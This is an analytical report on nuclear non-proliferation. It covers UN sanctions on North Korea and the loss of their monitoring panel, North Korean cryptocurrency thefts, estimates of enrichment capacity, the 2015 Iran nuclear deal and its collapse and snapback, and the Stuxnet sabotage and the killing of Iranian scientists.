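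Russia went from tolerating sanctions evasion to buying North Korean arms. North Korea supplied it with at least 100 ballistic missiles, nine million artillery shells and rockets, and more than 11,000 troops for the war in Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. By taking the weapons, Russia broke an arms ban that is among the oldest of the sanctions and that it had voted for twice.

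A panel of UN experts had published findings on sanctions violations since 2010, but its mandate needed renewal every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, according to Dayton Daily News' *US and allies accuse North Korea and Russia*. Thirteen Security Council members voted to keep the panel and China abstained. Russia had wanted the Council to set an expiry date for the sanctions themselves. When the Council did not, Russia used its veto to end the panel's monitoring.

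The sanctions remain in force because they have no expiry date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The panel that monitored the sanctions, however, needed the Council's agreement to continue, so Russia was able to close it with a single veto.

In October 2024 eleven governments set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Like the panel, the team publishes reports on violations. In its first report, it noted that North Korea had fired more than 120 ballistic missiles during the years when the Council was passing its ten resolutions.

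The new team's findings carry less weight with governments that distrust Washington than the panel's did. The panel included a Chinese and a Russian expert, while the new team has no UN mandate and consists only of the United States and its allies and close partners. The team may be able to report more bluntly, though, because no member has an interest in softening the text.

*The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) shows how the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) works. The report covers North Korean labourers in China, Russia, Africa and other parts of Asia, all of whom should have gone home by December 2019. It draws on information from member governments and open sources, though the team acknowledges that it cannot independently verify everything the media have reported. Before publishing, the team warned 35 countries that it had evidence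 about workers on their territory, so that they could respond or act first. The team can embarrass governments this way, but it cannot force them to act.

### Stolen cryptocurrency

Export bans work by stopping buyers. If Chinese traders may not buy North Korean coal, the coal earns nothing. Stealing digital money requires no buyer, ship, port or work permit. The sanctions were least designed to stop this kind of theft, and it has become the largest measured source of income that gets around them.

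North Korean hackers stole $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to MSMT figures in Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. Most of the 2025 sum came from one theft from Bybit, an exchange in Dubai. The US State Department later added $400 million, bringing the year's total above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The security firm CrowdStrike put the 2025 total at $2.02 billion, up 51 per cent on the year before, as Fortune (2026) reported. CrowdStrike's figures imply about $1.3 billion for 2024, slightly more than MSMT's, but both sets of figures show an increase from 2024 to 2025.

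On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion within minutes from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later, the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also blames for the Bybit theft, according to ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026). Binance promised to reimburse its customers in full.

The Binance theft was about three times the total stolen in 2025, which was a record at the time. It was also more than twice what North Korea earned from all recorded exports in 2016, the last full year before the toughest bans. The research firm Chainalysis puts losses to suspected North Korean hacks from 2021 through 2026 at more than $13 billion (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), and the Binance theft accounts for nearly half of that.

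North Korea will receive less than the $6.3 billion stolen. Investigators and companies froze about $3 billion within days. The analysis firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions that moved the rest through 12,000 digital wallets, with the money going to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks the hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor usually hands its loot straight to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of further freezes, but the discount they demand is unknown. The roughly $3.3 billion that escaped the first freeze is still more than North Korea earned from a year's exports before the bans.

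American officials say that the stolen money pays for the nuclear programme. Some of it surely does, but nobody outside Pyongyang can say how much, because stolen money can also buy fuel or food and free up other money for warheads. Even with cash, North Korea still has to get centrifuge parts across a border, where the older bans on goods can make smuggling harder.

### The arsenal and the plants in 2026

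North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006, 2009 and 2013, twice in 2016, and once in September 2017. It called the last one a hydrogen bomb, and the blast was far larger than those from its earlier tests. It has not tested since, though the IAEA judged in 2024 that the test site remained ready.

The yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that by January 2026 North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads and had enough fissile material for at least 90. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, expect the stockpile to grow. The Federation of American Scientists also estimates about 60, but its figure is hardly independent, because the SIPRI chapter summarises work that Kristensen and Korda publish through the Federation. Jung (2025), in *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, reports a think tank's estimate of up to 150.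 Because these estimates differ by a factor of more than two, outsiders know only that the arsenal is in the dozens or low hundreds and is increasing.

In a report dated 28 August 2026 and released in September, the IAEA identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, a two-storey building with room for up to 28 cascades (groups of linked centrifuges that enrich uranium in steps). The agency also saw signs that an annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had been enriching uranium since January, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). In November, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi reported an extension to the older Yongbyon plant. Work had begun in mid-September and the exterior was finished by late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

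Lewis and Lair estimate how much uranium these plants could make from the number of centrifuges. They assume 164 centrifuges per cascade, so 28 cascades would hold 4,592 machines. Each machine does about four units of enrichment work a year, a figure that North Korean scientists once gave and that fits the type of centrifuge Khan supplied. The building would then do about 18,400 units of work a year, enough for some 85 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Adding the 232 kilograms they estimate for the other halls gives about 317 kilograms a year.

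The research group VERTIC estimates that North Korea can produce 375 kilograms of enriched uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). The IAEA assumes that one bomb takes roughly 25 kilograms of uranium-235. By that measure, the plants could supply material for about 13 to 15 bombs a year, in addition to the plutonium from the old reactor. Both estimates are for capacity, and the plants may produce less.

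### What satellites can and cannot show

Under the deal reached in the talks China hosted, IAEA inspectors returned to Yongbyon in July 2007 to monitor plants that North Korea had shut down. They had to leave again in April 2009, and the agency has since relied on satellite images and published material.

Reactors are fairly easy to monitor from above because they produce heat. The IAEA knew that the small reactor at Yongbyon was running because it discharged cooling water, and the agency could detect shutdowns of a few days because the discharge stopped. In December 2023 it saw melting ice and steam where water from a new light-water reactor entered the river, which showed that the water was warm and the reactor had started up. Smoke or steam from the heating plant beside the reprocessing building can also be a sign of work inside, but a less reliable one. In 2023 the agency judged the activity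 there consistent with either waste treatment or maintenance.

Satellite images reveal far less about an enrichment plant, a large hall full of spinning centrifuges that looks much like any other factory from above. They can show the hall's size, when it was built and its cooling units, but not how many centrifuges are inside, how well they run or how enriched the product is. The IAEA could not confirm the number, performance or operating rate of the centrifuges in the new building, according to Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026). Lewis and Lair had to assume those figures.

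Remote monitoring quickly identified the new building at Yongbyon as a possible enrichment plant but did not confirm that it was one. Analysts at Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, dated the start of construction to mid-December 2024. The following June, Grossi pointed out that the building's size and features resembled those of the Kangson plant. But in April 2026 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency was still calling it a "probable" enrichment facility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs*. Grossi said the same month that any increase in output was "not easy to calculate" without a visit (Euronews (2026)).

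The confirmation came on 3 June 2026, when state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un, the country's leader, walking between rows of centrifuges. The IAEA matched the interior to satellite pictures taken before the roof went on. Lewis and Lair's estimates for the older halls also rest on pictures from Kim's earlier visits. Outsiders' best evidence about North Korean enrichment is therefore material that North Korea chose to release, presumably to impress them.

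Lewis and Lair date Kangson's completion to 2003, but researchers first publicly identified it in 2018. Intelligence agencies may have known sooner. A satellite picture from 2002 shows it under construction while inspectors were living at Yongbyon and certifying that the freeze there held. The picture doesn't show when the centrifuges arrived, but it makes the American accusation of that year more credible.

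There is still no agreed list of sites. The Korea Times gives three places where North Korea is believed to enrich uranium, including Kusong, which is missing from Lewis and Lair's table. South Korea's unification minister has counted four facilities, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). In 1992, inspectors used a few swabs to prove that North Korea was lying about events two years earlier. Inspectors have now had no access for 17 years, and satellites cannot take samples, so nobody could draw up a reliable inventory without North Korea's help.

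### Did the sanctions fail?

The sanctions have plainly failed to achieve what the UN Security Council demanded, and North Korea repeatedly says so. In September 2026, its foreign ministry declared that no new sanctions would block the country's development (Daily Maverick's *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports* (2026)). In October, after eleven countries and the European Union reaffirmed their commitment to enforcing the sanctions, it called their statement a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

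Defenders of sanctions reply that disarmament is the wrong test. They argue that sanctions slowed the nuclear programme, made it more expensive and served as a warning to other governments considering one.

The weakest claim for sanctions is that they slowed the programme. By Lewis and Lair's figures, the enrichment halls that existed at the end of 2017 could make about 159 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, and the halls added since then, including the new one at Yongbyon, could make about as much again. Capacity has therefore roughly doubled under the strictest sanctions the Security Council has ever imposed. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) quotes a similar boast from Kim, that capacity had "more than doubled" in five years. It might have tripled without sanctions. But the only major part of the programme that stopped and never restarted is the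 pair of large graphite reactors, and they stopped because of the 1994 deal.

There is better evidence that sanctions hurt North Korea. At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, Kim told President Trump he would dismantle Yongbyon in return for sanctions relief. By his foreign minister's account, he wanted an end to the parts of the 2016 and 2017 resolutions that hurt the civilian economy. He did not ask first for security guarantees or diplomatic recognition. North Korea would not have offered to dismantle its main nuclear site if it were indifferent to those sanctions. ABC News also cites experts who think North Korea now seeks recognition as a nuclear state partly to demand an end to sanctions.

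No new country has tested a nuclear weapon since North Korea did in 2006. But very few were trying to build one, and Iran, the most likely imitator, was itself under sanctions for much of that time. One case cannot show whether sanctions deter imitators, so statistical studies covering many countries are a better guide.

The timing is also a reason not to judge the sanctions too harshly. For the first ten years, the Council mostly banned parts and luxury goods. Broad limits on North Korea's income began only in March 2016, after the fourth nuclear test, and the first oil cap came after the sixth. The strong sanctions therefore came too late to prevent a North Korean bomb, and could only be traded for limits on it.

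The two governments came closest to such a trade in Hanoi. According to Lewis and Lair's table, Yongbyon then held a little over half of North Korea's known enrichment capacity and its only source of plutonium. Trump turned the offer down, saying that Kim wanted all the sanctions lifted and that there were other plants besides Yongbyon. He was right about the other plants, and the two sides never agreed on what dismantling Yongbyon would include. Still, the offer looks better now than it did then, because sanctions relief has lost much of its value to North Korea. In 2019 the country had few other ways to replace its lost exports. By late 2026 it was selling arms to a permanent member of the Security Council, and its hackers could steal more in a few minutes than the export bans had cost it in two years.

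## The 2015 Iran nuclear deal and its collapse

The strictest sanctions on North Korea came after its fourth nuclear test. Iran came under comparable pressure in 2012, when it had thousands of centrifuges but no bomb. In the 2015 deal, it accepted tighter limits on its nuclear work than the NPT requires of any member. It kept to the main limits until 2019, a year after the United States abandoned the deal.

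### Secret sites and rejected offers

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was secretly building two nuclear plants. One, at Natanz, would enrich uranium. The other, at Arak, would make heavy water, which is used in reactors that can run on natural uranium and are well suited to producing plutonium. President Mohammad Khatami acknowledged both sites in February 2003, and in June the IAEA reported that Iran had failed to meet its safeguards obligations.

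Britain, France and Germany (the E3) then offered talks instead of referring Iran to the Security Council. Iran agreed in October 2003 to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol. The arrangement broke down in August 2005. Iran resumed enrichment at Natanz early in 2006, and the IAEA's Board sent the case to the Council.

Iran reads Article IV of the NPT as giving it a right to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. It argues that it needed to make its own fuel because foreign suppliers had let it down after the 1979 revolution, and that Western governments refused every compromise that left it with working centrifuges. There is some truth in this argument. Iran thought the E3's 2005 proposal demanded much and offered little in return. In May 2010 it agreed with Brazil and Turkey to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium abroad in exchange for fuel for a research reactor.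 The United States rejected the deal, and within a month the Security Council passed its toughest sanctions resolution on Iran.

Western governments replied that a country interested only in fuel had no reason to hide its plants. In September 2009 President Barack Obama revealed another hidden plant, built under a mountain at Fordow. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran ran an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). Talks had not stopped Iran's nuclear work either. Hassan Rouhani, who negotiated with the E3, later said that Iran had mastered an earlier step in the fuel process while the talks went on. By the time of the 2010 offer, Iran's uranium stock had grown so much that Iran would have kept about as much as it sent away.

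The treaty's text does not settle the argument, because Article IV does not mention enrichment and makes the right depend on keeping the promise not to seek weapons.

### Did sanctions bring Iran to the table?

In July 2006 the Security Council first demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. That December it banned the supply of nuclear and missile technology to Iran and froze the assets of named people and companies. Resolutions in 2007, 2008 and 2010 extended the bans to arms and tightened controls on banks and shipping. Like the early sanctions on North Korea, these measures mostly targeted the weapons programme and the people running it.

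In 2012 the United States and the EU used sanctions to reduce Iran's income. The EU stopped buying Iranian oil, barred its companies from insuring the cargoes, and cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States threatened foreign banks and oil buyers with the loss of their American business. Iran's oil exports roughly halved, and its currency lost more than half its value.

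Secret talks between American and Iranian officials began in Oman in March 2013. Rouhani won the presidency that June and promised to end Iran's isolation. Because the talks began before he was elected, his election cannot fully explain why Iran negotiated. The fall in its oil income was probably another reason.

But the sanctions had not stopped Iran from adding centrifuges. It had nearly 20,000 by the time of the 2015 deal, judging by the number that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, counts as removed. The Western governments had also made concessions. The Council had demanded for seven years that Iran stop enrichment, but in the interim deal of November 2013 these governments agreed to work towards a "mutually defined enrichment programme", according to the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*.

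Sanctions gave Iran a strong reason to bargain, but even at their harshest they did not make it give up enrichment. Iran probably would not have agreed to anything until the other side stopped demanding that it do so.

### The limits and their expiry dates

The Iran nuclear deal is officially titled the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) and usually called the JCPOA. Iran concluded it in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with the E3/EU+3, a group made up of Britain, France, Germany, the EU, China, Russia and the United States. Most of its limits ran from 16 January 2016, when the deal took full effect.

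| What Iran accepted | How long | Until |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type (IR-1) | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Only small-scale testing of advanced centrifuges, with some loosening after eight and a half years | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent, and only at Natanz | 15 years | January 2031 |
| A stockpile of at most 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use, at up to 3.67 per cent | 15 years | January 2031 |
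| No enrichment and no nuclear material at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No reprocessing, and no work with uranium or plutonium metal | 15 years | January 2031 |
| IAEA monitoring of the main moving parts of centrifuges | 20 years | January 2036 |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
| All spent fuel from the rebuilt Arak reactor leaves the country | Life of the reactor | No date |
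| No work on designing a nuclear explosive | Unlimited | No date |

Iran also had to fill the core vessel of the unfinished Arak reactor with concrete and rebuild the reactor to a design that would produce little plutonium.

The cap on enrichment level matters more than the percentages suggest. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235, and enrichment removes the others. Roughly 190 atoms are left at 3.67 per cent, 35 at 20 per cent, fewer than 12 at 60 per cent and about eight at 90 per cent. Real plants also lose some uranium-235, but the pattern holds. Most of the removal happens at low enrichment levels, so uranium at 60 per cent is very nearly weapons material.

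The cap on centrifuges limited how fast Iran could enrich uranium. An IR-1 centrifuge does a little under one unit of enrichment work a year, so the 5,060 allowed under the deal could do perhaps 4,500. Making enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes between 5,000 and 6,000 units starting from natural uranium, or around a fifth less starting from the permitted stockpile. Iran would therefore have needed about a year, which was also the Obama administration's estimate of its breakout time under the deal. The administration's estimate before the deal was two or three months.

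### Inspectors and the 24-day clock

The IAEA could visit Iran's declared enrichment plants every day and install electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. Inspectors also tracked uranium from the ore-processing plants onward and kept count of centrifuge parts. To build a secret enrichment plant without inspectors noticing missing uranium or parts, Iran would have needed a second, hidden supply of both. Inspectors in North Korea under the 1994 agreement had no comparable view beyond the frozen plants.

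Inspectors also needed a way into places that Iran had not declared. The IAEA would first tell Iran its concerns and ask for an explanation. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the agency could request access. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on a visit or another way to resolve the concern. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the deal's eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it. The commission needed only five votes to decide, so the United States, the E3 and the EU could insist on an inspection over the objections of Iran, Russia and China.

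Critics said that 24 days would give Iran time to clean up. The danger was modest for nuclear material, because traces of uranium are extremely hard to remove. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA Board cited man-made uranium particles from undeclared places in Iran and complained that Iran had been "sanitizing locations". The critics had a better case about other weapons work, because engineers could empty a workshop for testing conventional explosives, or carry off the computers, well within 24 days. The first exchange of questions also had no deadline, so the real delay could be longer.

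### Sanctions relief

Iran had to act first. It got rid of 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two-thirds of the total, by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's count. The IAEA verified the work on 16 January 2016, and the other side lifted its sanctions the same day. This sequence avoided the deadlock in the Agreed Framework, where North Korea was waiting for reactors that were held up until inspections took place.

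The relief covered the 2012 measures on oil, banking, insurance and shipping, as well as the earlier UN resolutions. The United States also agreed to allow sales of passenger aircraft to Iran and imports of Iranian carpets and food. It kept its sanctions over missiles, human rights and support for armed groups, and many foreign banks avoided doing business with Iran for fear of violating them.

The deal was a political commitment that nobody signed. In the text it agreed with the E3/EU+3, Iran stated that it would treat a return of the nuclear sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part".

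### How snapback worked

To make the UN sanctions restorable without giving Russia or China a veto, the negotiators reversed the question on which the Council would vote.

A participant with a complaint about Iran first took it to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers could take another 15 days, while a three-member advisory board gave an opinion. The Commission then had five more days. If the complaint was still unresolved, the participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member had proposed one after ten days, the Council's president had to do so. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

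Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution needed to keep them lifted. Sievers and Daws (2020) report in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* that some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". They add that the sanctions would also return if the resolution fell short of the nine votes it needed, which gave the Council's ten elected members a say.

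Snapback restored all the lifted UN sanctions at once, so it could not be used as a small punishment. Iran had also said that it might respond by ending its compliance. A government would therefore use snapback only if it was ready to lose the deal or thought the deal was already lost.

The dispute process was also one-sided. On paper, Iran could take a complaint against the United States through the same stages, but the only penalty at the end was UN sanctions on Iran.

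### Three years of compliance and an American exit

The IAEA checked Iran's performance under the deal from 16 January 2016 to 8 May 2019, according to its *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency reported measurements and left governments to judge compliance. By its figures, Iran stayed within the caps on enrichment, stockpile and centrifuges throughout those years. Iran slightly exceeded its heavy water allowance twice in 2016 and exported the excess. The Trump administration disliked the deal but certified in April 2017 that Iran was complying, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

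President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that its limits would expire, that it did nothing about Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups in the region, and that inspectors had no unqualified right to enter military sites. He also pointed to an archive that Israeli agents had taken from Tehran, which he considered proof that Iran had lied about its past weapons work. He did not accuse Iran of exceeding the deal's limits in his speech announcing the withdrawal, and the United States did not take its complaints through the deal's dispute procedure.

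The sanctions that the United States reimposed in 2018 again meant that foreign companies could lose their American business if they traded with Iran. Most large European firms left Iran, and its oil exports fell further than they had after 2012. The E3 opposed the American decision and set up a channel for trade without dollars, but it completed only one transaction.

In August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that it had left only a "non-binding political arrangement". It claimed that it could still trigger snapback because the Security Council's 2015 resolution endorsing the deal still named it as a participant. Most of the Council disagreed, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

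### From 3.67 to 60 per cent

Iran waited a year after the American withdrawal before announcing, on 8 May 2019, that it would reduce its compliance in steps. In July it exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level. It resumed enriching at Fordow in November, and in January 2020 it dropped the last restrictions on its enrichment. The E3 responded by opening the dispute procedure, but Sievers and Daws note that the participants soon extended its deadline indefinitely. The Europeans were trying to save the deal, and the next step in the procedure might have ended it.

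The later breaches were far more serious. Iran began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021. On 23 February it stopped implementing all its commitments under the deal, along with the Additional Protocol. In April, days after sabotage at Natanz, it began enriching to 60 per cent. Talks with the Biden administration came close to reviving the deal in 2022. They failed partly because Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw from it again, which no American president can give, and partly because Iran wanted the IAEA to close its investigation of undeclared sites.

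In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras and instruments that the IAEA had installed under the deal. Inspectors could still measure uranium at the declared plants, but they could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran had made or where it had put them. The IAEA says it can never restore its continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production.

Iran said that its uranium enriched to 60 per cent was for peaceful use. In March 2025, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi pointed out that no other country without nuclear weapons was making it. The stock had grown from 182 to 275 kilograms in the previous quarter, according to Iran International's *Iran is only non-nuclear armed state enriching uranium to 60%, IAEA says* (2025). It was about 409 kilograms by mid-May and an estimated 440.9 kilograms on 13 June, when Israel began bombing. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of the June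 total.

By then Iran's total stockpile, across all enrichment levels, was 9,874.9 kilograms of uranium. The deal had allowed about 200 kilograms, not counting the fluorine in the gas. Iran also had more than 20,000 centrifuges in place, many of them faster than the IR-1. In July 2024 the American Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, had put breakout time at one or two weeks, down from a year under the deal.

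### How many bombs is 440.9 kilograms?

The IAEA defines a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contained about 264.5 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. That was enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Grossi also gave the figure of ten, and added that it did not mean Iran had a weapon.

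The yardstick is imprecise. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that it is the approximate amount of material with which the IAEA cannot rule out somebody making a nuclear explosive. It allows for manufacturing losses and is not the minimum needed for a bomb. The agency uses it mainly to decide how often inspectors must visit. A skilled designer might need less than 25 kilograms, and the US Department of Energy's own figure for plutonium is half the IAEA's. But further enrichment would leave some of the uranium-235 behind as waste. Ten is a reasonable round number, though the true figure depends on a weapon design that outsiders have not seen.

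### The finding of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against (DW).

The finding concerned old nuclear work at three undeclared places, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The IAEA had concluded that they belonged to a secret, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had kept leftover nuclear material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 until 2018, then moved it, and the IAEA did not know where it had gone. Iran insisted that it had declared everything. The Board also called the stock of 60 per cent uranium a serious concern, but the finding did not rest on it, because the NPT sets no ceiling on enrichment and Iran had produced the uranium under inspection.

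Iran answered the vote by announcing a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect the site the next day, 13 June, but cancelled when the Israeli attack began.

### Who broke the deal?

Supporters of the JCPOA say that it was working until its most powerful participant, the United States, withdrew. The timeline supports this. Iran kept to the caps on enrichment while it received sanctions relief, and for a year after the relief ended. It began enriching to 60 per cent almost three years after the American withdrawal. If the deal had survived, Iran would have been allowed at most 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas in June 2025, and no uranium at 60 per cent.

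Opponents say the deal only postponed the problem. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, warned that Iran could build and store advanced centrifuges from the eighth year, giving it a "surge capacity" as soon as the early limits ended. Obama conceded in 2015 that breakout time might shrink almost to zero after about year 13.

The deal's text allows a rough test of the warning about a surge. From the end of year eight, Iran could make up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, without the rotors that make them work. That would have come to 800 incomplete centrifuges by January 2026. After the deal collapsed, Iran had more than 20,000 working centrifuges installed before that date. Obama's concession is harder to answer, because the caps on stockpile and enrichment level would both have ended in January 2031. Negotiators would have needed to agree new limits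 by then, with less sanctions relief to offer in return. That was a good reason to seek a longer deal, but a poor reason to give up, without a replacement, limits that had more than twelve years left to run.

Under the deal, the IAEA closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work in December 2015. Iran still had undeclared items from that work stored at Turquzabad, and kept them there for more than two years while the deal was in force. No public evidence shows that Iran used them to make weapons. But Iran had not fully disclosed its past work, and the participants had accepted an incomplete history to get the caps.

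Some defenders of the withdrawal argue that pressure would have produced a better deal if President Biden had enforced the sanctions as strictly as Trump did, and they note that most of Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium dates from Biden's term. Looser enforcement probably gave Iran more money, but Iran had already broken the main caps in 2019 and 2020, when the pressure was strongest.

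The American withdrawal is therefore the better explanation of why the deal collapsed when it did, but it does not explain how far Iran went afterwards. The deal allowed Iran to stop performing its commitments "in part", so Iran could have exceeded the caps slightly and left the cameras running while maintaining its complaint about the withdrawal. Instead, it chose to produce enriched uranium with little plausible civilian use and to remove the inspectors' instruments. It took both steps while diplomats were trying to revive the deal, and both made the old limits less valuable.

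### The sanctions return

The E3 triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. They acted then because their right to use it was due to expire on 18 October, ten years after the participants adopted the deal. In return for extending that deadline, they wanted Iran to readmit inspectors, account for its enriched uranium and resume talks with Washington.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put forward the required resolution on 8 September but delayed the vote while negotiations continued, according to Security Council Report (2025). Two days later Grossi announced an agreement with Iran on how inspections might resume, but it did not satisfy the Europeans. On 19 September four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against, and two abstained, according to the United Nations. South Korea abstained on its own draft. The resolution fell five votes short of the nine it needed,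 so it would have failed even without the reversed veto.

China and Russia then proposed extending the sanctions relief by six months, but UN News' *Resolution to avoid 'snapback' of UN sanctions on Iran fails* (2025) reported that the Council voted this down too. The sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, the date given in the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*, when it was still the evening of 27 September in New York.

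The old resolutions froze Iranian assets abroad and banned arms sales, missile tests and nuclear trade. They also restored the Council's original demand that Iran stop all enrichment and reprocessing, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that had long opposed the deal. This formally returned the Council to its position before the 2013 compromise. Iran declared the deal over on 18 October.

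Russia and China regard the snapback as illegal. They and Iran argue that the Europeans had themselves broken the deal by failing to make up for the American sanctions and by keeping EU missile and nuclear sanctions that were due to end in October 2023. The Europeans did keep those sanctions, but they justified this by pointing to Iran's own breaches. They also have the stronger position under the wording of the Security Council's resolution, which required only a notification from a participant that "believes" there is significant non-performance. It did not require that participant to have complied with the deal itself, and Britain, France and Germany were undoubtedly still participants in 2025.

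A correct reading of the text has not restored the bodies meant to enforce the sanctions. The restored resolutions provided for a sanctions committee and a panel of experts to monitor violations. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed members for the panel, but they never won approval. On 10 September 2026, a day after the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Council, Russia and China were opposing a push to revive the committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later, eleven members voted for an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

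Sievers and Daws noticed in 2020 that the Security Council's resolution spelled out how the sanctions would return but did not explicitly deal with who would oversee them. Snapback protected the sanctions from a veto, but not the monitoring. The sanctions on Iran, like those on North Korea, are still in force, but no UN experts report who is breaking them. The United States and the E3 could form their own monitoring team, like the one that replaced the North Korea panel.

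## Sabotage, air strikes and the loss of inspections in Iran

For well over a decade before the first air strikes in June 2025, Iran faced sabotage of its nuclear plants and killings of its scientists, as well as diplomatic pressure and sanctions. Most accounts attribute these attacks to Israel and sometimes to the United States.

### Stuxnet and the killing of scientists

The best-known sabotage was Stuxnet, malware that a Belarusian security firm discovered in June 2010. It could spread on USB sticks, which allowed it to reach the control systems at Natanz that had no internet connection. It did nothing harmful on most computers, but when it found the industrial controllers that ran the centrifuges, it interfered with the machines while showing the operators recordings of normal readings.

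An early version of Stuxnet closed valves so that pressure built up inside the centrifuges. A later version changed their speed. Iran's oldest type of centrifuge, the IR-1, normally spun about 1,064 times a second. For 15 minutes, Stuxnet raised that to 1,410, roughly the most the rotor could stand. Some weeks later it slowed the machines almost to a halt, then restored the normal speed. IR-1s often broke down anyway, so Iranian engineers had good reason to blame the failures on their own workmanship.

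Journalists have traced Stuxnet to a joint American and Israeli operation that began under President George W. Bush and continued under President Obama. Neither government has admitted responsibility.

In late 2009 and early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, and most analysts attribute the loss to Stuxnet. The IAEA counted about 4,900 centrifuges actually enriching uranium in mid-2009 and under 3,800 early the next year. The number was back above 4,800 by November 2010, and the plant's monthly output of low-enriched uranium did not fall in the meantime. American officials privately claimed a delay of 18 months to two years. A delay that long is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's counts, unless Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster than it did.

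Stuxnet did modest damage at Natanz, and inspectors did not lose access because of it. Outsiders can check that claim about the damage only because IAEA inspectors were visiting the plant throughout and counting the centrifuges.

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four scientists connected to the nuclear programme, three with bombs and one by shooting. In November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work. Iran blamed Israel for all five deaths. In June 2025 Israel killed more than a dozen scientists in the first days of its bombing of Iran, and this time acknowledged the killings.

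It is hard to say how much time the killings gained. Iran had thousands of trained nuclear staff, and enrichment expanded after each of the early deaths. The deaths of 2020 and 2025 may have mattered more because experts in weapon design are scarcer, but nobody outside Iran can measure their effect.

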